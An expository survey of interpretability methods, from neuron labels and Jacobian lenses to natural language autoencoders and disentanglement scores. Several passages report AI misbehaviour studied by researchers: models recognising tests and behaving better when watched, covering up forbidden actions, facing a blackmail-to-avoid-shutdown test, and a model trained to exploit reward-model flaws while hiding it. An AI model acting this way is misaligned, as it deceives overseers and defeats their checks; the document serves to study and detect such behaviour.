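Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now aims to make direct progress on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, using whatever method works. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by reconstruction and sparsity. It now considers this a significant mistake, because reducing the error without eliminating it does not show what an SAE can be used for. The team learned far more from tasks with a measurable result, such as the probing experiments. It also concluded that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering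 still seemed far out of reach.

The post's main example of a better approach is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only one direction with a known effect, not a full account of the network.

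The DeepMind team does not say that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. One reader objected in the comments that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and have uses nobody could have predicted. Another reader replied that most progress happens in small steps.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed on December 3, 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

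Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the behaviour of new models than with disappointing tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems in future, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete description of the network.

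## Can an activation be described in words, and how is the description checked?

To learn what a model was representing at a given moment, investigators need a description they can read. A probe returns a score for one property chosen in advance, and an SAE returns a list of features that somebody has to label. Other methods turn activations into words more directly, producing anything from short labels for neurons to paragraphs about a single vector. Less constrained descriptions can express more, but they also leave more room for fabrication.

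### Labels for neurons

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, together with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then gets the label and other passages without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
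3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

More than 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8, which is well under 1% of the total.

Such a score is useful only if a worse label would get a lower one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested many scores for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They used data that mark which inputs contain a concept. In one test they randomly removed half of the marks, and in the other they randomly added as many false marks as there were true ones. A good score should fall in both tests, but many common scores hardly changed in one or the other.

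Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a dog, and a neuron fires on exactly those 100.

| Score for the label "dog" | Correct records | Half deleted | 100 false ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "dog" photographs on which the neuron fires | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share of the neuron's photographs recorded as "dog" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
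| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the photographs have no dog and no activation. Intersection over union, the score from *Network Dissection*, passes both tests. Correlation also passes, as long as the test inputs are a random sample. Bills and colleagues also scored labels on a mix of strongly activating and random passages, which requires fewer passages because most neurons are inactive on most text. In the dog example, a test on the 100 dog photographs and 100 random others would include only about one of the false records, so the correlation would stay near 1. A label that is much too broad can therefore score high on this kind of mix.

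These labels also describe only when a neuron fires. One neuron adds "John" after both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out that its automatic label does not mention "John", because the label is based on the neuron's inputs and only its output is consistent across the two cases.

### The logit lens

A second group of methods looks at what an activation does to the output. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at a middle layer and treats it as if it were already the last one:

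$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before $W_U$. Applying norm and then $W_U$ to an activation produces a ranked list of tokens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes the many such lenses that researchers have since built.

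The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that a network need not do this, since only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0) and later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, so "spider" reaches the output as (0, 1). If the row of $W_U$ for "spider" is (0, 1) and the row for "ant" is (1, 0), the logit lens reads "ant" from the middle layer.

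The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map with a constant term for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. However, the map can learn to predict the answer from early hints, so the readout shows the answer at layers where the model is still computing an earlier step.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the correction from the model itself. If somebody changes the residual stream $h_\ell$ slightly at token $t$, the final vectors change at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that says how much each final coordinate changes for a small change in each coordinate of $h_\ell$. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses its average:

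$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{prompts},\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average covers many prompts, every token $t$ in them and every token $s$ from $t$ onwards. In the "spider" and "ant" example, $J_\ell$ is the 90-degree turn, so the J-lens reads "spider" correctly. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

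Averaging over contexts separates what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in a single context. Suppose the "spider" activation always raises the score of "spider" by 1, and also raises the score of one other word by 1, such as "eight" after a question about legs or "silk" after one about webs. If the other word is different in each of ten contexts, the average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.1 for each of the other words. The readout therefore lists the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

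*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects this average to linear regression. For normally distributed data, the average slope of a function equals the slope of its best straight-line fit. For example, if $f(x) = x^3$ and $x$ is standard normal, the average of the slope $3x^2$ is 3, which is also the least-squares slope. If activations were normally distributed, $J_\ell$ would therefore be the best linear predictor of the final vectors. Real activations are not, and the paper works out the resulting errors.

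Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per coordinate of the residual stream for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, though 10 prompts were enough to outperform the other two lenses. Once $J_\ell$ is computed, reading an activation requires a single matrix multiplication.

### What the tests of the J-lens showed

Gurnee and colleagues first tested reading with six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The J-lens found the missing concept more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively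 later layers.

The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token, where the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst, behind the logit lens. How well a lens predicts the output is therefore a poor basis for choosing one to study intermediate steps.

They next tested whether the model uses the directions that the lens finds. Each token has a J-lens vector, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, measured how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{+}h$, and exchanged the two amounts:

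$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. This edit changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the edit produced the answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

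Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, before the model had computed the answer. If the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The objection about dormant routes also applies less to these edits than to distributed alignment search, because nobody trained the J-lens vectors to make swaps succeed.

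Gurnee and colleagues then asked how much of a concept the lens covers. They built concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens, and split each vector into two parts. The first, which they call the J-space part, was the closest match to the vector that they could get by adding a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. The second was the remainder. They repeated the swaps on Sonnet 4.5 with each part separately.

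| Swap made with | Naming a chosen item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for 6–7% of a concept vector's variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions, yet it produced most of the effect. When the experimenters also held the J-space part at its original value, the success rate of the remaining part fell from 28% to 6%. The naming result is less surprising than the reasoning result, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make the model produce particular words.

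Other tasks do not depend on the words in the readout. In one experiment, the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the readout in both cases. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width while no numbers appeared in the readout. The count appeared there only when the question required it. The readout may therefore include words that the model isn't using for the current task and omit information that it is using.

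The J-lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, describes the J-lens as a useful but limited tool for generating hypotheses.

The noise in early layers could mean that they contain nothing to put into words, or that the lens fails there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens changes only how the J-lens computes the Jacobian, treating some nonlinear factors as constants during the backward pass so that errors build up less over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gave "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens only at layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens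 ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions also hurt the answers more than removing J-lens directions did. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

In October 2026 Anthropic released a further version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++ lens. Some tokens give very noisy Jacobians, and the plain average counts them as much as the rest. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds up the results with learned weights, $J_\ell^{++} = \sum_i w_{\ell,i} J_{\ell,i}$. In practice the weights mainly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and reports that the J++ lens reveals intermediate steps more reliably than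 either earlier lens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the weights of the J++ lens come from labelled tasks with a known intermediate step. The lens is therefore no longer unsupervised, and a fair comparison with the J-lens needs different kinds of tasks from those used to fit the weights.

It is also unclear how small a model can be before the J-lens stops working. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. At the first layer, it ranked the correct answer 11,184th. Some of this fits the finding that the J-lens predicts outputs poorly, but it also did worse on a test that was supposed to favour it. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they do not know how their results depend on model size.

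### Language models that read activations

A list of single words cannot express "the user is probably a nurse" or "the tool's result is wrong". A language model can write such sentences if it can take an activation as input. Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed in *Patchscopes* (2024) that this can work without any training:

1. Run the model on a text and save an activation, for example at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales".
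2. Write a second prompt that sets up a pattern, such as several names each followed by a short description, and end it with a placeholder.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, with the saved activation in place of the placeholder's own.
4. Read how the model continues.

In one example, activations from the first layers led to a description of Wales, the country, and those from slightly later layers led to a description of Diana.

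Training makes the answers much better. For *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt needed activations together with questions whose answers they already knew, and they got them from instructions:

1. Instruct a model to behave in some way, such as bringing up quantum mechanics.
2. Save activations from the conversation that follows.
3. Write questions about the conversation that the instruction answers, such as how the assistant will engage the user.
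4. Train a copy of the model to answer these questions when it receives the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues extended this to what they call activation oracles, which are meant to answer any question about any activation. They trained the oracles on more kinds of task and found that it helps to train first on rebuilding the text around an activation.

That finding makes a correct description hard to interpret. Suppose somebody saves an activation while a model reads "the capital of the country where sushi originated", and a verbaliser describes the activation as representing Tokyo. The model may have worked out Tokyo by then, but the verbaliser may also have recovered the text from the activation and worked out the answer itself, in which case the description reveals nothing about the first model's reasoning.

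Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a method with no access to the model's activations could do well on the usual tests of verbalisers. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the verbaliser knew rather than what the model under study knew. Jakkli and colleagues raised the same concern about activation oracles.

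In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some activation oracles on two or three million examples of rebuilding text before training them to answer questions. On one test, these oracles output attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question. Rewording a question also shifted their oracles' scores by up to about 10% in either direction, and the oracles could base false answers on the question's wording.

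Good answers to questions about a text are therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser describes a model's internal processing. The minimum control is to give the same questions to a language model that sees only the text. Questions are more informative when the verbaliser and the model under study would answer them differently.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, avoid both the questions and the known answers. They borrow the idea of an SAE, which has to rebuild an activation from its own description of it, but the description is ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts:

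- The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its last activation into an estimate of $h$.

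Training minimises the average squared error of the estimate,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{verbaliser}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

Papers usually report the results as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}\,/\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

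The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the model and need a warm start, because the verbaliser has never received an activation from a middle layer as input and writes nonsense. The researchers cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be processing at the cut. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

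In the main stage, both parts train together without summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to favour descriptions that lead to smaller errors, with a penalty for moving too far from the warm start. The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary regression. The finished autoencoders explain 0.6–0.8 of the variance. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

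The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

### Hidden codes and false claims

The two parts could develop a private code, in which word order or odd phrases carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information. The reconstructor therefore relies mainly on what the words mean, though more training could change this.

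Meaningful text can still be false. Descriptions from all three Claude models studied contained many wrong claims about the input, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be compared with the text and check them, and found three patterns:

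- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a poor test for a single claim.

The most important claims are about what the model was computing, and there is no text to compare them with. The three patterns may or may not hold for these claims.

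Researchers can check such a claim by comparing it with the results of another method. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer. The researchers then traced how SAE entries influenced the answer. Entries for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the answer more than the entries for the tool's result did. In another case, descriptions helped researchers trace a tendency to answer in the wrong language to faulty training data.

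### Editing the description

A description can also be the starting point for an intervention. When Opus 4.6 has to add a second line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it usually ends the line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the descriptions already mention a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text of the description, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and used the difference $\Delta$ between the two results for steering:

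$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5.

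Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions at a single token, changing only the word for reward so that even numbers were penalised. The model gave odd numbers more often than it had before the edit, and more often than when they added a random vector. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

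### Does the model know it is being tested?

Anthropic uses these autoencoders to look for cases where a model thinks it is being tested but does not write that down. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and declined. In the example the paper shows, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations described the situation as a constructed scenario designed to manipulate it.

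Nobody can directly check what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in three ways that should raise or lower awareness. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and had another model check the description of each token's activation for signs of awareness. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description showed such signs.

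| Change | Result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests; 4% (2 of 50) in real coding sessions | the texts differ, and a verbaliser can describe the text |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | rose and fell as expected on all six tests | the verbaliser may be reading the added vector |
| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise | the texts differ |

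On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the models never wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The two flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing tests, so the topic of a text can trigger the measure.

The concern about rebuilt text applies to two of the changes, because a benchmark question looks different from a user's request whether or not the model detects the difference. Steering addresses this concern better because it changes the activations while keeping the prompt the same. But it adds a vector made from prompts stating that the model is being tested, and a verbaliser that can read that vector might still miss the weaker signals that arise without steering. Together, the three results make it likely that the descriptions carry some information about awareness, but they don't show that any particular description is correct.

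The percentages are not estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm in one description out of a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the model expressed in its own writing, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response with thousands. Describing more tokens takes a lot of computation, since each description requires up to about 500 tokens of output, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript.

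### Finding a hidden goal

The final test used the descriptions in an investigation, where an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Anthropic had trained this version to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from invented documents about a University of Oxford study. These documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

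Agents that could only talk to the model and read the descriptions found the cause without searching any training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had entries for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Descriptions from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not the flaws in reward models, while those from a layer just before the middle mentioned both, and sometimes the Oxford study itself.

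Some of these descriptions came from prompts that didn't mention reward models, so the verbaliser cannot have copied the idea from the text. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the trained model, so its own weights also contained what the invented documents had taught. A description that names the Oxford study may therefore come from the activation or from those weights. This may not matter to an auditor, because either source reveals something true about the model. To attribute the idea to the activation, researchers would need to repeat the test with a verbaliser that had never learned about the study.

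## What makes one representation better than another?

Probes, dictionaries and verbalisers help researchers describe a representation, but a description doesn't show whether the representation is good. Researchers usually judge that by training a probe for some later task on each network's embeddings and comparing the accuracies. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, warn that this can produce models that overfit the few datasets commonly used for testing.

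Accuracy also can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Suppose one network has the hidden vector $(x, x)$ and the output $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$, while a second has the hidden vector $(100x, -99x)$ and the output $h_1 + h_2$. Both networks output $x$ for every input, so their accuracy is the same on any test set. But adding 0.01 to the first output weight increases the first network's output by 1% and doubles the second's.

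Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this mathematically for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. Two such networks can have the same function but different representations, or similar representations but different functions. They found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to use a representation suited to its task, but that neither low generalisation error nor robustness to noise in the input does.

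### Informative, invariant, disentangled

The best-known criteria come from *Representation Learning*, a 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. A good representation should be informative, meaning it keeps what matters about the input. It should also be invariant to nuisances, such as the lighting in a photograph when the task is to name the object.

These two aims conflict when nobody knows the later task. Lighting is a nuisance for naming an object but useful for guessing the time of day. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommended disentangling as many of the factors behind the data as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Disentangling means keeping separate factors in separate parts of the representation, so that a later task can be done using only the relevant parts.

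### Scoring disentanglement

Eastwood and Williams turned these ideas into three scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Their method needs data whose true factors are known, so researchers mostly use it on computer-generated images. For each factor $j$, they train a model to predict the factor from the representation's units, then record in a table the importance $R_{ij}$ of each unit $i$ for the prediction.

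- **Disentanglement** is high for a unit that matters for only one factor. With $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$ and $K$ factors, the score is $D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$.
- **Completeness** is high for a factor that depends on only one unit. The formula is the same, but with each column of the table scaled to sum to 1 instead of each row, and with the number of units as the base of the logarithm.
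- **Informativeness** is how accurately the models predict the factors.

Here is an example with three units and three factors:

| | Colour | Size | Position | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | |

Two-thirds of unit 2's importance is for size and one-third is for position, so its disentanglement score is 0.42. Unit 3 is perfectly disentangled, but it accounts for only half of the importance for position, so position has a completeness of 0.37. Weighting each unit by its share of the total importance gives an overall disentanglement score of $\frac{1}{3}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(0.42) + \frac{1}{6}(1) = 0.71$. The average completeness is 0.79.

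The first two scores depend on the choice of axes. Suppose unit 1 holds colour and unit 2 holds size, and we replace them with their sum and their difference. Each new unit is equally important for both factors, so its disentanglement is 0.37 instead of 1, but a linear probe can still recover colour and size exactly. A low score for the residual stream would therefore mean little, since its axes are arbitrary.

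*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applies a similar idea to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. It measures the mutual information between each neuron and each of several hundred diagnoses in records of emergency visits, then computes what share of a neuron's total goes to one diagnosis. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly tied to a diagnosis on both measures. This result depends on a strict correction for testing so many neuron-diagnosis pairs. The shares also depend on the list of concepts, because a neuron's total is divided only among the concepts listed, so a neuron can look specialised when the list omits other things it responds to.

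### Can a network find the factors without labels?

In 2017 Higgins, Matthey and colleagues proposed a way to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images, the β-VAE. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image $x$ into a few numbers $z$ and rebuilds the image from them. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number, and the decoder receives a random sample. Training maximises

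$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder for passing on information about the image, and it grows as the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ moves away from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which the coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A coordinate that ignores the image adds nothing to this penalty. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, and a larger β increases the weight of the penalty, which makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. On simple images, single coordinates of a β-VAE often came to control one factor each, such as an object's position or size.

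Locatello, Bauer and colleagues showed in 2019 that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone. Their paper, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proves that for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution but mix every factor into every coordinate.

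The case of two normally distributed factors shows why. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so are

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A decoder that first undoes this rotation produces the same images from $z'$ as the original decoder from $z$. The images therefore contain no evidence about whether the true factors are "size" and "colour" or two mixtures of them. If the factors have other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, rotate, and convert back.

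The theorem allows for methods with suitable built-in assumptions, and the β-VAE has some. Its encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius argued in 2019 that this makes the training loss lower for some rotations than for others. To test whether such assumptions help in practice, Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method and its setting together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

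They also found no consistent evidence that disentangled representations let models learn later tasks from fewer examples. In the same year, van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues did find faster learning on visual puzzles, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

### What is enough to identify the factors?

Most responses to the theorem add a little information. In one follow-up, Locatello and colleagues found that labels for 0.01–0.5% of the images were enough to select good models. In another, *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), they used pairs of images that share at least one factor, without recording which. In the example above, such pairs can distinguish the true coordinates from the mixed ones. If two images have the same size but different colours, one true coordinate stays the same, while both mixed coordinates change.

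This is part of the wider theory of identifiability, which concerns when the data determine a model's hidden variables. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved in 2020 that the factors can be recovered, up to simple transformations, if we also observe a variable that shifts their distributions, such as the time or a class label. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) didn't need this extra variable, but assumed that the factors are not normally distributed and that small steps in the factors change the image by equal amounts.

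Networks trained to predict labels or the next word have a different guarantee. According to Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability*, many such models have the same representation up to a linear map if they assign equal likelihood to the data and a further condition holds. This would help explain why linear probes work on so many networks. But a linear map can mix every factor into every unit, so the guarantee doesn't cover disentanglement. It also requires the likelihoods to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in 2025 that models whose predictions are very close can still have dissimilar representations.

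Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers separate factors without being explicitly trained to. They ran five small random processes side by side and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so a token did not reveal that it had five parts. A network could track all combinations of the hidden states jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, and the processes occupied separate subspaces at right angles to one another, even in models wide enough for all 242 dimensions.

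When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on one another, so that separating them hurt prediction, the transformers still represented them separately at first and added dimensions later. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because sequences carry information about how the factors change over time, and the researchers tested only for separate subspaces, not for one factor per unit.

### A score without labels: effective rank

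Disentanglement scores need known factors, and accuracy needs labelled tasks. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that needs neither. The measure is meant for image models trained without labels to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture. This training can squeeze all embeddings into a few dimensions, which destroys information that later tasks might need.

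RankMe estimates how many dimensions the embeddings really use. Put the embeddings of many images in a matrix, one per row, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, the score is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

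Four equal singular values give a score of 4, and a single nonzero one gives a score of 1. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 2.56, although the matrix's ordinary rank is 4.

Across hundreds of training runs, choosing settings by RankMe gave nearly the same final accuracy as choosing them with labels, including on datasets other than the one used for training. The score works best for comparing runs of the same method. A high rank doesn't guarantee quality, since random vectors also fill every dimension. *LiDAR* (Thilak et al., 2023) reports that a variant counting only the dimensions useful for the training task predicts the best settings considerably better than RankMe.

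More dimensions are also not generally better. Shai and colleagues' transformers moved towards fewer dimensions as they learned the structure of their data, so a falling effective rank would have looked like a failure. Effective rank can detect one known fault in one family of training methods, but we can't use it to rank representations across different kinds of network.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

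Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform well despite having a poor representation. They studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws the whole picture. Researchers can draw each hidden unit's activations in the same way to see what the unit does at every position.

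The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. At each step a visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to make the next 15. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a copy of those layers new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps using all 256 × 256 pixels, its picture looked identical to the original.

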